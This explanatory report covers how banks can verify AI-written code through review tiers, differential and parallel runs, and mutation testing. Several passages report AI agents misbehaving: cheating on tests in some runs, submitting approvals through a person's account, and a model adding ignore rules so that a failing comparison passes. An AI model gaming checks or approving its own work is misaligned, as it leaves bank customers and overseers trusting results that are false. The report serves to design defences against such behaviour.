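Details can move a change into a higher tier. If a help page states the wrong overdraft fee, some customers will rely on it. A report needs the same care as the fee rule if a regulator receives it or a later job in the batch run reads its file. Even a one-line edit to the scheduler's job list is critical.

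A bank should therefore set a change's tier by what the change touches, not by how its author describes it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well AI models review code, found cases where a model trusted a misleading description or code comment. A short program can set the tier instead, for example by assigning a starting tier of high or critical to any edit to files that post money, route orders or set the order in which jobs run. Anyone should be able to raise a tier, but lowering one should take a second person's agreement.

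### What the five changes must pass

A language model can draft all five. For the help page, someone from the product team reads the text, and a program checks any fees in the text against the fee table. For the report, staff run the new version on a past month whose figures the finance department has already reconciled with the ledger, and the report's owner approves the change.

Someone who knows the product needs to write down the fee rule, with worked examples that include amounts just above and below each limit, before the model writes any code. A programmer then reads every line of that code, and testers run the old and new versions on the same accounts. If the fee changes on any account outside the group the product team named, they send the change back.

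The model can write the code for the order router, but a person should choose a flag name the firm has never used. Two people who know the router read the change. Testers send the new kind of order to both the old and new versions of the router, a test that would have exposed Power Peg. The firm also needs order limits that work outside the router, in case these checks miss an error.

In the data migration, the same model should not write both the conversion programs and the queries that check them. If it misreads an old record layout, it may repeat the mistake in the queries, and the totals will agree despite the error. The bank also needs a full rehearsal, plus either a tested way to return to the old system or a plan for working without one. Executives should see the last test results before they give up the old system, which did not happen at TSB. For both critical changes, the bank should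 not give the model access to the passwords for live systems.

### How much code people can read

High and critical changes need human readers, and people read code slowly. Suppose a bank receives 200 changes a day, each 300 lines long, and a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour:

- All 200 changes: 60,000 lines, or 150 reviewer-hours a day
- Three times as many changes, once AI writes most of them: 180,000 lines, or 450 hours
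- Only the riskiest tenth of those 600 changes: 18,000 lines, or 45 hours

The assumed reading speed is probably too fast for old COBOL. At 200 lines an hour, all three figures double. If a reviewer can concentrate on code for four hours a day, the bank needs 38 reviewers for 150 hours, 113 for 450 hours and 12 for 45 hours. A bank that cannot hire 75 more people who understand its core systems has to leave some changes unread.

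If people read only the riskiest tenth of changes, no person reads the other 540 a day, including any risky ones sorted into too low a tier. The bank can check the sorting by having people read a random 20 of the 540, which takes only 15 hours a day. If 1% of the unread changes belong in a higher tier, a month of sampling (400 changes) has a 98% chance of finding at least one.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to about 84%.

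The company was not a bank, and it paid for unlimited use of the tools, so most banks will probably see a slower rise. The gains were small in its older code, so a bank's mobile app team may run out of reviewers well before its core banking team does.

### Approving without reading

Reviews can become less thorough while the approval records look the same. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that people approved without comment stayed at about 50%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many as before without comment.

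A reviewer who leaves no comments isn't necessarily careless, because a good change may need none. Reviewers also didn't go easier on AI, since changes with an AI label drew about 9% more comments than changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The problem seems to be a shortage of review time more than misplaced trust in AI.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This is weaker evidence for a bank, because staff reverse a change only when they know it is wrong, and a translation that rounds interest differently from the original code could run for years before anyone notices.

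Reviewers in open-source projects seem less wary of AI-written changes when a person was involved in making them. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged changes that people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else, while only 1.3% of the changes that AI submitted alone closed without one. Part of the gap may come from small projects whose owners have no colleague to ask. Manji's *Who Approved This?* (2026) examined changes merged at a fintech start-up under a rule that someone other than the author must approve them. For 27% of those changes, the only approval was one that an AI agent had submitted through a person's account. For high and critical changes, a bank could ask approvers for something an agent can't supply, such as a physical security key.

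Bulda and Degtiarenko warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement over one's own, and say developers should not produce AI code faster than they can consciously review it. Fatigue adds to the problem. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what programmers write about reviewing, quotes one who felt more drained after a few hours of reading AI code than after twice as long writing code. Another expected review to become "performative" wherever there are more changes than reviewers can thoughtfully evaluate.

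The bank can make superficial reviews easier to spot in two ways. It can ask reviewers of high-tier changes to write down something they could know only from reading the code, such as which other programs use an altered field. It can also add a few known faults to the review queue each month, without telling reviewers which changes contain them, and remove them before release. The share of these faults that reviewers find is the bank's own catch rate, which few banks have.

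### AI models as reviewers

In *SWR-Bench* (2025), fewer than one in ten comments from each of four automated review tools matched a real problem. Some combinations of tool and model produced more than seven false alarms per change. These figures may make the tools look worse than they are, since Yang and colleagues point out that such benchmarks count a comment as wrong if it finds a problem the human reviewers missed.

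Three studies from the autumn of 2026 tested newer models as code reviewers. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six models judge short Python and Java programs, some correct and some with a planted bug. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 patches for Django, the website toolkit. All 90 had passed their ordinary tests, but stronger tests and a comparison with the official fixes showed that 55 were wrong. Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 changes from open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had found and fixed, and counted how often a model named that bug in its first five comments.

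| Study | Material | Faults the AI missed | Correct code it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farrag | Short programs with planted bugs | About 1% | 3.7% to 5.9% |
| Shen and colleagues | Patches that had passed their tests | 45% to 78% | About 9% |
| Yang and colleagues | Real changes, best model | 28% | Not measured |

The miss rates differ mainly because the code under review differs. A planted bug in a short function is easier to spot than the errors in the wrong Django patches, which had all passed a set of tests. A bank's reviewers also see code after testing, so the Django figures are more relevant. But for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, it is debatable whether the original request required the behaviour that the stronger tests checked. Shen and one co-author work for Trust My Bot, whose product has an AI reviewer check every change, so they had no commercial reason to make the results look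 bad.

About 17% of the Django patches that pass the ordinary tests fail the stronger ones. If an AI reviewer accepts 45% of these wrong patches and rejects 9% of the correct ones, about 9% of the patches it accepts will be wrong. That makes the reviewer useful, at an average of about nine cents a review with Claude Opus 5.5, but too many wrong patches would still get through for it to replace the other checks.

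The best model's catch rate in the study by Yang and colleagues rose from 47.7% to 71.9% in the five months to July 2026. It was up to 25.5% lower on two very large private codebases at one company, where fewer bugs were visible in the changed lines. Models also did worse on large changes and on bug fixes, perhaps because they focused on whether the fix worked and missed what else it broke. A patch to a core banking program combines several of these difficulties.

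False alarms are a smaller problem now than in 2025, and researchers can overcount them when their answer keys mark buggy programs as correct. Farrag found defects in 79 programs that had passed an audit as correct, and the tests supplied with one benchmark defined their checks but never ran them. Asking the models to explain each rejection and propose a fix added about two false alarms per 100 correct programs. But when the models rejected a buggy program, 99.5% of their explanations identified the planted bug, which gives a person something specific to check. Some proposed fixes broke correct programs, so a bank should test them like any other change.

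The larger burden is the time people spend reading AI reviewers' comments. If a bank makes 600 changes a day and each gets five comments, reading all 3,000 at two minutes each would take 100 hours a day, more than twice the time it takes to read the riskiest tenth of the code. Comments on low-tier changes can go back to the model that wrote the code, and people should read only those on higher-tier changes.

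AI review comments can distract human reviewers. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which experienced developers who saw AI reviews found more low-severity problems but not more high-severity ones, and saved no time. Reviewers would probably do better if they read the change once before opening the AI's comments, though the experiment did not test this.

### Faults that review and tests both miss

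Suppose review misses 40% of faults and tests miss 20%. If their errors are independent, meaning that a fault the tests miss is no more likely than any other to get past the reviewer, the two together miss 0.40 × 0.20 = 8%, so 80 of every 1,000 faults reach customers. If the reviewer misses every fault that the tests miss, the two together miss 20%, so 200 of every 1,000 reach customers, and review has caught nothing the tests didn't. A bank that knows only the two separate rates cannot tell which figure it is closer to.

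*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same missile-defence program without discussing it, then ran every program on a million random inputs. Twenty-three of the programs were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, but two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so that independence would predict. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

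About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, several students checking whether three points lie on a straight line forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Different people went wrong in the same places because some parts of the problem were harder, not because of the specification.

AI-written programs also tend to fail on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Taking the majority answer of three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues,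 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Majority voting achieved less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model had written all the versions.

Using a model from another company helps, but less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. When models graded other models' answers, they tended to mark a wrong answer as right if they would have given it themselves. Code review differs greatly from answering multiple-choice questions, but an AI reviewer could approve a mistaken program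 for the same reason.

The blind spots that matter most to a bank probably involve rules that nobody wrote into the code. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude caught every bug in a set that an experienced programmer would recognise. When finding a bug required unstated knowledge of the business, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong method to estimate an interest rate between two known rates. In all five reviews, the AI objected to an assumption about sorting but missed this error and judged the function correct.

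Using the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known ones is an easy error to miss. Suppose the one-year rate is 4% and the two-year rate is 5%. A straight line between them gives 4.50% for eighteen months. Another common method draws the line through the logarithms of the discount factors (today's value of a dollar paid later) and gives about 4.67%. Both are reasonable, and only the bank's own documents can show which one a product uses.

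A second check adds most when it draws on information the first one lacked. If a model writes the code, the tests and the review from the same ambiguous request, all three can be wrong together. An employee who works out the correct fee for an account from its terms, without looking at the code, is much less likely to repeat the model's mistake. A bank can estimate how often review and testing miss the same faults by putting known faults through both and counting how many neither catches.

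### Approval boards

Many firms also send major changes to a change approval board. The FCA's 2021 review, *Implementing Technology Change*, examined about a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. Boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021). Some firms' boards had not rejected any changes, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). The FCA suggested that boards may act more as flight control than as a check on quality. Osborne Clarke's *FCA publishes analysis of risks and impact of new technology* (2021) describes this as "rubber-stamping" and says firms' confidence in their own oversight did not match the other findings.

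The 90% approval rate is weaker evidence against the boards than it sounds. Only 1.6% of all changes caused an incident, and major changes were twice as likely as standard ones to cause one. If about 3% of major changes cause incidents, a board that rejected only those changes would still approve 97%. A board that rejects nothing all year is harder to defend, unless staff had already withdrawn the weak proposals.

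At an incident rate of 1.6%, a bank that makes 200 changes a day has about three incidents a day, and one that makes 600 has nearly ten. In the FCA's data, 14% of incidents affected customers, so the busier bank would have more than one incident a day that affects customers. A board that meets for two hours a week could spend about seven seconds on each change at the first bank and less than three at the second.

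The FCA also looked at which firms' changes succeeded. Regulation Tomorrow reports that firms with smaller, more frequent releases did better than those with long release cycles, as did firms that managed risk continuously instead of at intervals. Simmons & Simmons adds that firms with automated releases had higher success rates, and that firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old had proportionally fewer incidents. Firms that relied heavily on old technology had more failed changes.

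These are correlations from 2019, before AI wrote much of the code. A firm with modern systems can release every day because its systems are easy to change, so a bank with forty-year-old COBOL would not get the same results just by releasing more often. Small changes are still worth insisting on, since both people and AI models review them better. However, at the company that He and colleagues studied, changes labelled as AI-written were about 56% longer than comparable ones. A bank could set a maximum length for AI-written changes in the high and critical tiers and return anything longer for the author to split.

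A board that has only seconds to review each change should stop reviewing most of them. Moyle, Traill and Tyndall (2021), in a summary also called *Implementing Technology Change*, recommend agreeing different categories of change with suppliers and governing each differently, and the same approach works inside a bank. The board would set the tiers and adjust them when an incident or the random sample shows that a faulty change was in the wrong tier. A named owner would approve each medium-tier change, and the programmer who read the code would approve each high-tier one. The bank would record who made each decision, and regulators may later ask for that record.

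That would leave the board time for the critical changes. Its members can't reread the code, but they can ask which planned tests the team dropped, who agreed to drop them, and how the bank would return to the old system.

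## Running old and new code side by side

A bank with too few people to read every change can still test each one by running it beside the code it would replace. A differential test gives the old and new versions the same input and compares their outputs automatically. Nobody has to read the code, so the test works even on code that nobody at the bank understands.

The old program can serve as the reference because it is often the only complete specification the bank has. A manual may give the overdraft fee, but it probably doesn't cover a customer who closes the account on the day the fee falls due. A tester can find out what happens by running the COBOL program on such an account. If possible, the old program should run on its usual mainframe with its usual compiler, since a different machine or compiler can change its results.

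### Recording and replaying a night's work

A recording must include everything that can affect the result. For a batch job, that means the input files, the database as it stood before the job, the business date and any replies from other systems. A vendor paper hosted by Microsoft describes a common arrangement in which testers keep copies of the database from before (A) and after (B) the old job runs. They then run the new job starting from A and compare the resulting database (C) with B. If B and C differ, programmers correct the new job and run it again from A as often as they like.

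It helps to compare the old and new outputs after each job as well as at the end of the night. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* points out that testing a full program makes it harder to locate a fault, and locating one in a chain of 300 jobs is harder still.

Real recordings contain names, salaries and account numbers, so the bank has to mask them before programmers or an outside AI model can use them. If account 40718 becomes 93352 in one file, it must become 93352 in every file, or payments will no longer match their accounts. Masking can also remove the cases testers most need, for example by replacing a blank surname or a stray character from 1991 with a tidy invented name. To check for this, the bank can run the old program on both the original and masked data inside its secure systems and compare the amounts.

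Another option is to replay the real data inside those systems and mask only the results. Google Cloud's *Batch comparison overview* describes a tool that can do this, which is part of Dual Run, Google's product for testing programs that a firm is moving off a mainframe. The tool compares records field by field and sorts them into full matches, partial matches and records that exist on only one side.

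When comparing outputs, users can allow small differences in numbers and times, ignore spaces and letter case, and leave out chosen records. These settings reduce false alarms, but each can hide a real error. A one-cent tolerance on daily interest would accept 14 cents where the COBOL code calculates 13, so amounts of money should match exactly.

The comparison also needs to cover every output. When Ferenczi and colleagues checked their 33,429-line translation at American Express, they compared the order of the program's reads and writes but not the contents of 36,362 records it wrote. A wrong amount in one of those records could have gone undetected unless it also showed up somewhere else.

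### Sorting the differences

Suppose the old and new code produce different results for one record in 10,000 on a night with 50 million records. Spending ten minutes on each of the 5,000 differences would take staff more than 800 hours. One wrong rounding rule can produce thousands of differences, so staff should group them by program, field and product, then investigate one example from each group.

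Some differences have nothing to do with the new code. Diffy, a testing tool that Twitter built, sends each request to one copy of the new version and two copies of the old one, as X's *Diffy* explains. If the two old copies disagree about a field, such as a time stamp, that field is probably just noise. The remaining groups need a decision, as in these invented examples:

| Field | Old program | New program | Cause | What to do |
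|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily interest | $0.13 | $0.14 | Translation error | Correct the new code |
| Fee on an account closed that day | Charged twice | Charged once | Old bug | Usually copy it for now |
| Customer name | "SMITH" and 25 spaces | "SMITH" | Formatting, harmless only if no later program reads the file by position | Ignore spaces in this field alone |

AI translators sometimes fix old bugs without being asked. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) examined eleven research systems that use language models to translate C, an older programming language, into Rust, a newer one designed to prevent memory errors. Hassnain ran the original programs beside their translations and found 160 defects. In 12 of them, the Rust followed a bug fix or a recorded expected answer instead of what the C program did. A bank might welcome such a correction,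 but it should know about the change before customers notice it.

AI can help with the sorting too. Hassnain had a language model group the differences by cause, then labelled a sample of 12 without seeing the model's answers. The two sets of labels matched on the cause of all nine defects in the sample but differed on whether two of the 12 cases should count as defects. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that people should still decide which differences are acceptable.

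GitHub's *Scientist* (2015) describes a tool that compares old and new code in live use and lets teams set rules to ignore mismatches with a known cause. Each of these rules makes the test a little weaker. If the model that writes the code can also add rules, it can make a failing comparison pass, so a person should approve each rule.

### What the translators' own checks missed

All eleven systems that Hassnain examined had released faulty translations. Of the 160 defects, 93 gave wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 faulty translations, 81 of them without comparing the original and translated programs on an input that would have exposed the fault. In one case, a command meant to print the last three bytes of a file printed the last three lines.

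In three more cases, the check ran an input that could expose the error but compared only part of the result. One relied on a test suite that signalled success even when its tests failed. The checks that compared full outputs on the right inputs worked, so the main problem was the choice of inputs.

One system released 20 files that its own log listed as rejected, and six of them were defective. A short program can prevent this by checking that the files going into live use are identical to the ones that passed.

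These were research systems, some from 2024, so the counts are a poor guide to how often current models make mistakes. The counts also concern C, not COBOL.

### The parallel run

A replay uses work that the old system has already finished. In a parallel run, both systems process current work, but only the old system's results count. Thoughtworks' *Parallel run with reconciliation* (2020) calls parallel running an old technique that often helps when a firm replaces legacy code.

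*Mitigate mainframe migration risks with Dual Run* (Gomathinayagam and Nikl, 2023) describes how Google's version works. At first the mainframe is the primary system, so customers and other systems receive its results, and the new system repeats the work as the secondary. When the results match well enough, the two swap roles, and the mainframe runs as the secondary until the firm shuts it down.

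During the first stage, operators periodically copy data between the two systems to bring them back into line. Otherwise a wrong balance on Monday would also make Tuesday's interest wrong, and staff would investigate the same fault every day. But this can hide slow errors, because a loan balance that drifts by a cent a day is corrected each time. A bank could leave a few thousand accounts out of the copying to make any drift visible.

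The new system must not act on the outside world during the run, or every salary would go out twice. Uber had this problem in 2018 when it built a new service to hold money on riders' cards. Gajera and Blinn (2019), in *Migrating Functionality Between Large-scale Production Systems Seamlessly*, explain the solution:

1. The old system sent the real request to the payment provider, and Uber stored both the request and the reply.
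2. After a short delay, the new service received a copy of the same work and prepared its own request to the provider.
3. A program compared the new request with the stored one.
4. The new service received the stored reply instead of contacting the provider, and Uber checked that both systems ended in the same state.

Within a few days, the comparison turned up dozens of mismatches in the requests, along with faults in how the new service handled unusual cases. Uber fixed them and kept the comparison running until the migration was complete.

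A bank would need to do the same for payments, letters, text messages and reports to credit agencies. It should also give the secondary system no passwords or network connections that could reach the real recipients, in case the software that intercepts its messages fails.

If the new system's request differs from the old system's, the stored reply may not fit it. The new system also never connects to the payment network, so a parallel run cannot test whether it can handle a slow or broken connection. Unless the bank gives the new system its full traffic at full speed, it still needs a separate load test.

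### Results and costs

Santander has completed the best-documented bank migration of this kind. In June 2025 it finished moving its core banking system in Spain to Gravity, a cloud-based platform that let it run work on the mainframe and in the cloud at the same time before switching. Santander (2025) says the Spanish bank handles more than 4.3 billion transactions a year and that more than 1,000 people worked on the project. Santander (2025) announced in November that its Mexican bank had also finished. Euromoney's *The world's best bank for consumers 2025* (2025) reports that the group is retiring its old mainframes after running the two systems in parallel.

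Santander's migration shows that a very large bank can complete such a move. But the bank hasn't said how many mismatches it found or how many errors reached customers, and Google, which built Dual Run on Santander's technology, has a commercial interest in it.

American Express tested a new platform for approving card payments on copies of live traffic. The platform had to reproduce processing rules that had accumulated over many years. American Express' *Migrating the Payments Network Twice with Zero Downtime* (2026) says that neither this migration nor a later one interrupted any transactions. The company does not say how many discrepancies it found, but it has since used the same method to test new features. A bank that accepts AI-written changes every day would need to keep this kind of testing in place permanently.

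Parallel running takes a long time. GFT's *Global credit card provider migrates COBOL applications in record time* describes a plan to move a card company with more than 200 batch jobs to Java. The plan allowed nine months for analysis, conversion and testing, then three to six months for the parallel run. Gomathinayagam and Nikl say the first stage of Dual Run typically takes up most of a migration's time.

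AI shortens the conversion much more than the parallel run. GFT and the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco say that AI agents have cut the time to move batch work off the mainframe by up to 70%. IT Finanzmagazin's *GFT und Itaú Unibanco* (2026) points out that they haven't said how long the work took before or how many jobs have moved. Even if the card company cut its first nine months by 70%, the whole project would shrink by only 42% to 53%, and the parallel run would take up more than half of the remaining time. Managers would be under pressure to cut the parallel run.

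### How many matches are enough

Suppose each transaction has a small probability p of coming out wrong. The chance that n transactions in a row all come out right is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn). The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. A surgeon who has had no such complication in 300 operations can conclude only that the risk is probably below 1%.

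Take a bank with 50 million transactions a day that will accept at most one expected error a day. It needs p to be no more than 1 in 50 million:

3/n = 1/50,000,000, so n = 150,000,000

If the old and new code run side by side for three days without a real error, the bank can rule out more than one expected error a day with 95% confidence. The required run is three days for a bank of any size, because a bank with a tenth of the traffic can accept ten times the error rate. Ruling out more than one expected error a week takes three weeks, and more than one a year takes three years. If the run produces one real error, the upper bound on the error rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of transactions compared.

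The count also applies to only one version of the code. If programmers fix a fault on the second day, the count restarts at zero for the new version, so a team that changes the program every day would never complete the three days.

Replaying the same recorded traffic against each new version is faster but doesn't solve the problem. If programmers or a model have repaired the code until it matched that recording, the final run will show no mismatches, whatever the error rate on other traffic. The bound is valid only if it comes from recordings that weren't used in the repairs. Of the 25 translators in Hassnain's survey that used test runs to guide repairs, only six had reported results on other inputs.

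A bank that receives hundreds of AI-written changes a day can't give each one its own three-day run alongside the old code. It could combine a week's changes to a core program into one version and run that for three days, but staff would then have more changes to search through when a result differed.

### Why three clean days can mislead

The rule assumes independent events with two possible outcomes and a constant probability, according to O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business*. Bank transactions break these assumptions, because one fault can affect every account of a certain type or every transaction on a certain date.

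For a fault that depends on the date, three days of traffic count as three observations, not 150 million. That is too few for the 3/n shortcut, but the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 63% on the share of days that go wrong. Even after 90 clean days, the upper bound would be about 12 bad days a year.

A parallel run over three ordinary days does not cover a year-end or a leap day. A run that began in December 2026 would have to last almost 15 months to reach the next 29 February. Three days may also miss a dormant product. If an old savings scheme has 100 accounts left and each has one transaction a year on a random day, there is a 44% chance that a three-day run includes no transactions from the scheme.

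Hassnain re-tested several translations, including one of a file compressor called Zopfli. The translation's makers reported that it had passed a million random inputs, which by the rule of three would put the error rate below three in a million. But all those inputs had at least ten characters. Given an empty file, the original writes a short valid output, while the translation writes nothing. A bank's batch job could easily receive an empty file on a public holiday.

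### Finding inputs for rare cases

The cheapest remedy is to choose recordings by date instead of taking the latest three days. A bank can keep the inputs from a year-end, a month-end, a tax change and the day after a long holiday, along with the rate tables in force at the time. For a leap day, testers can set the clocks on both test systems to 29 February 2028. For dormant products, they can invent a transaction for an account of every type and status.

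Tests that use randomly altered copies of real inputs can leave many of a program's branches untested. Entin and colleagues report that 500 such inputs per COBOL program ran 88% of the statements but only 53% of the branches.

Programs that search for new paths through the code do better. In July 2026, Ferenczi and colleagues used six search methods on COBOL programs, one of which tried every pair of values for related fields, such as account type and status. All six stopped at nearly the same point, because the remaining code ran only after an unusual sequence of replies from files and databases. An AI agent then made the same edits to the COBOL and Java versions so that tests could reach the blocked code. The researchers kept an edit only if it reached new code and the two versions still agreed. In a 4,114-line program, the edits raised the share of paragraphs (COBOL's named blocks of code)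 reached by the tests from 77% to 95%.

In their October study of the 33,429-line program, an agent instead worked backwards from individual branches. It found values that triggered a branch, then looked for an input at the start of the program that would produce them. The first 50 test cases covered 48% of branches, and it took another 799 to reach 78%. Once the cases exist, running them all through both versions takes about 12 minutes, so a bank could rerun them after every change.

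The October tests included only runs that ended successfully. A bank also needs cases in which a file is missing or a payment network refuses a request, and recordings often lack these. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes tests in which a language model invents the outside system's replies. An invented reply may be unrealistic, but the old and new code receive the same one, so a difference in their results is still worth investigating.

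The 849 cases were useful because they reached unusual code that ordinary traffic might not touch for years. If they had been a random sample, they would rule out only an error rate above 0.35%, which is about 177,000 errors a day at the bank with 50 million daily transactions. A bank needs to test with both unusual cases and a random sample.

### When the new version should behave differently

QCon's *Stress Free Change Validation at Netflix* describes a tool that replays the same requests against two versions of a service. The two versions should behave the same if the code was only restructured, but a new feature should cause one specific kind of difference.

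A bank can list the expected differences before the test. If a new rule should cut a $15 fee to $10 for 3,000 named accounts, the comparison should show exactly 3,000 changes of $5, and fee income should fall by $15,000. Someone still has to check the rule against the product terms.

Uber's *Ensuring Precision and Integrity* describes a similar method for accounting software. Uber records requests, replies and the resulting journal entries, replays them against new code, and updates the recorded entries when it expects the accounting to change. Staff check the new entries before they become the standard. A bank should not let the model that wrote the change do this check.

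### Flaws that normal inputs do not reveal

Recorded traffic comes almost entirely from honest customers, so it rarely exposes security flaws. The rule of three doesn't help, because it assumes inputs arrive by chance, while an attacker chooses them. A program that sends money to a thief whenever a transaction contains one particular 20-digit reference could match the old system on 150 million transactions and on the next billion.

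Some flaws don't change the output. For example, the AI-written Django password function replied too quickly for some accounts. GitHub's tool records how long each version takes, so it could reveal this kind of flaw, but only if someone replayed logins for the affected accounts.

Testers therefore need to add hostile inputs, such as oversized fields, commands hidden in a customer's name, and requests for another customer's account. The old program is a less reliable guide to security than to interest or fees. It may have run for decades behind staff terminals that no outsider could reach, and never checked who was asking because the terminal had already done so. If the new version copies that behaviour behind a mobile app, the two programs' results will match even though any customer may be able to read another's balance.

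## Finding out whether the tests are any good

A new feature has no old version to compare with, so someone has to write tests that specify the right answers. The model that wrote the code can also write the tests, but if it misunderstood the request, both may contain the same mistake.

Suppose a bank lets customers "spend up to" their overdraft limit. A customer with $100 in the account and a $50 limit should be able to pay exactly $150. If a model interprets "up to" as "less than", it will write code that rejects this payment and then a test that checks for the rejection, so the test will pass even though the code is wrong.

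### Tests written after the code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much seeing faulty code weakens the tests a model writes. They collected wrong answers that five models had given to short Python tasks, dropped the easily exposed ones, and asked the same models to write tests. Tests written in the same session as the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a fresh session from the task description alone. Giving the model both the description and the code helped very little, which suggests that a model that can see the code relies on it more than on the request.

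Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when told to check its own work and 4,374 from the description alone, but the smaller set caught more faults. Tests written from the code often triggered the faulty behaviour, but the expected answer in many of them seems to have been wrong.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) describes a function in a widely used Java library that compares two pieces of text and should treat "abc" as equal to "abc" even when the program stores them differently. A model that saw a faulty version of the function wrote a test requiring the two to differ, but when it saw the repaired version, it wrote a test requiring them to match. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), 3.84% of the tests that models wrote from faulty code confirmed the fault, while 2.98% caught it.

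Most of these models are small or no longer current, and 25% is low partly because Konstantinou and colleagues kept only the harder faults. Still, a bank can easily have the tests written first, from the description, in a session without access to the code. This helped even with deliberately vaguer descriptions. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also found that taking the expected answers from a written specification improves tests somewhat, but that people still have to check those answers. For the overdraft rule, someone from the product team can do that in a few minutes by working out what should happen to payments of $149.99, $150.00 and $150.01.

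Agents also sometimes pass a test without doing the task. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported cheating in 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A bank should therefore keep some tests where the agent can't read or edit them.

### Lines run and faults caught

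Firms often judge tests by coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing. Coverage is easy to measure, and low coverage is a useful warning because a test cannot catch a fault in a line it never runs. High coverage is much weaker evidence that the tests are good, since a test can run a line without checking what the line did. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, both sets of tests ran 95% to 99% of the lines, but one set caught nearly twice as many faults as the other.

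Mutation testing measures the checking directly. A tool plants a small deliberate fault in the code, called a mutant, and runs the tests again. If a test fails, it has caught the fault. If they all pass, the tests have a gap. In the overdraft example, the correct code refuses a payment when it is more than $150, and the tool changes "more than" to "at least":

| Test payment | Correct code | Code with the planted fault | Does the test catch it? |
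|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | Pays | Pays | No |
| $200 | Refuses | Refuses | No |
| $150 | Pays | Refuses | Yes |

The first two tests together run every line of the check and try both outcomes, so their coverage is 100%. They still miss the fault, and the tool reports the exact line and change they failed to detect. A tester can then add the $150 case.

Some planted faults don't change what a program does. For example, changing "has zero items" to "has zero items or fewer" has no effect, because a list can never have fewer than zero items. No test can catch such a change, so someone has to recognise it and set it aside.

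A more serious limit of mutation testing is that it treats the current code as correct. Suppose the model had wrongly used "at least" in the overdraft check from the start and written a test expecting the bank to refuse $150. Correcting it to "more than" would make that test fail, so the tool would count the correction as a caught fault. The tests could catch every planted fault while the bank went on refusing valid payments. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen make the same point, noting that mutation testing starts from tests that all pass, so testers would first have to remove any test that exposed an existing bug.

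One study examined how well mutation scores, the share of planted faults that tests catch, predict the detection of real bugs. It used 318 faulty methods from Java projects and about 100,000 tests written by 11 models. When the models saw correct code, those whose tests had higher mutation scores also caught more real bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 (1 would be a perfect match). The link was weak among tests by the same model. A bank could use mutation scores to choose between models, but for a single change the list of uncaught faults is more useful than the score.

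### Planted faults at Google and Meta

Google uses mutation testing in this way. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that more than 24,000 developers use. The system plants at most one fault in each changed line that the tests run. During code review, it shows the author and reviewers a limited number of the faults the tests missed. When the paper was written, the system had planted 16.9 million faults, and the existing tests had missed about one in eight.

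Developers at first judged only 15% of the faults they saw to be useful, dismissing ones such as a change to the starting size of a list. Google used their feedback to write rules about which faults to skip, and the useful share rose to 89%. The rules exclude logging, time limits and configuration flags. A trading firm would need different rules, because a reused flag contributed to Knight's trading losses.

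*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), by the same team, found that developers wrote more tests the longer they worked on files with planted faults, but found no such increase for files with only coverage reports. The projects had chosen to take part, so this was not a randomised trial. The team also examined past fixes for serious bugs and found evidence that the system would have flagged a gap in the tests when developers introduced the bugs.

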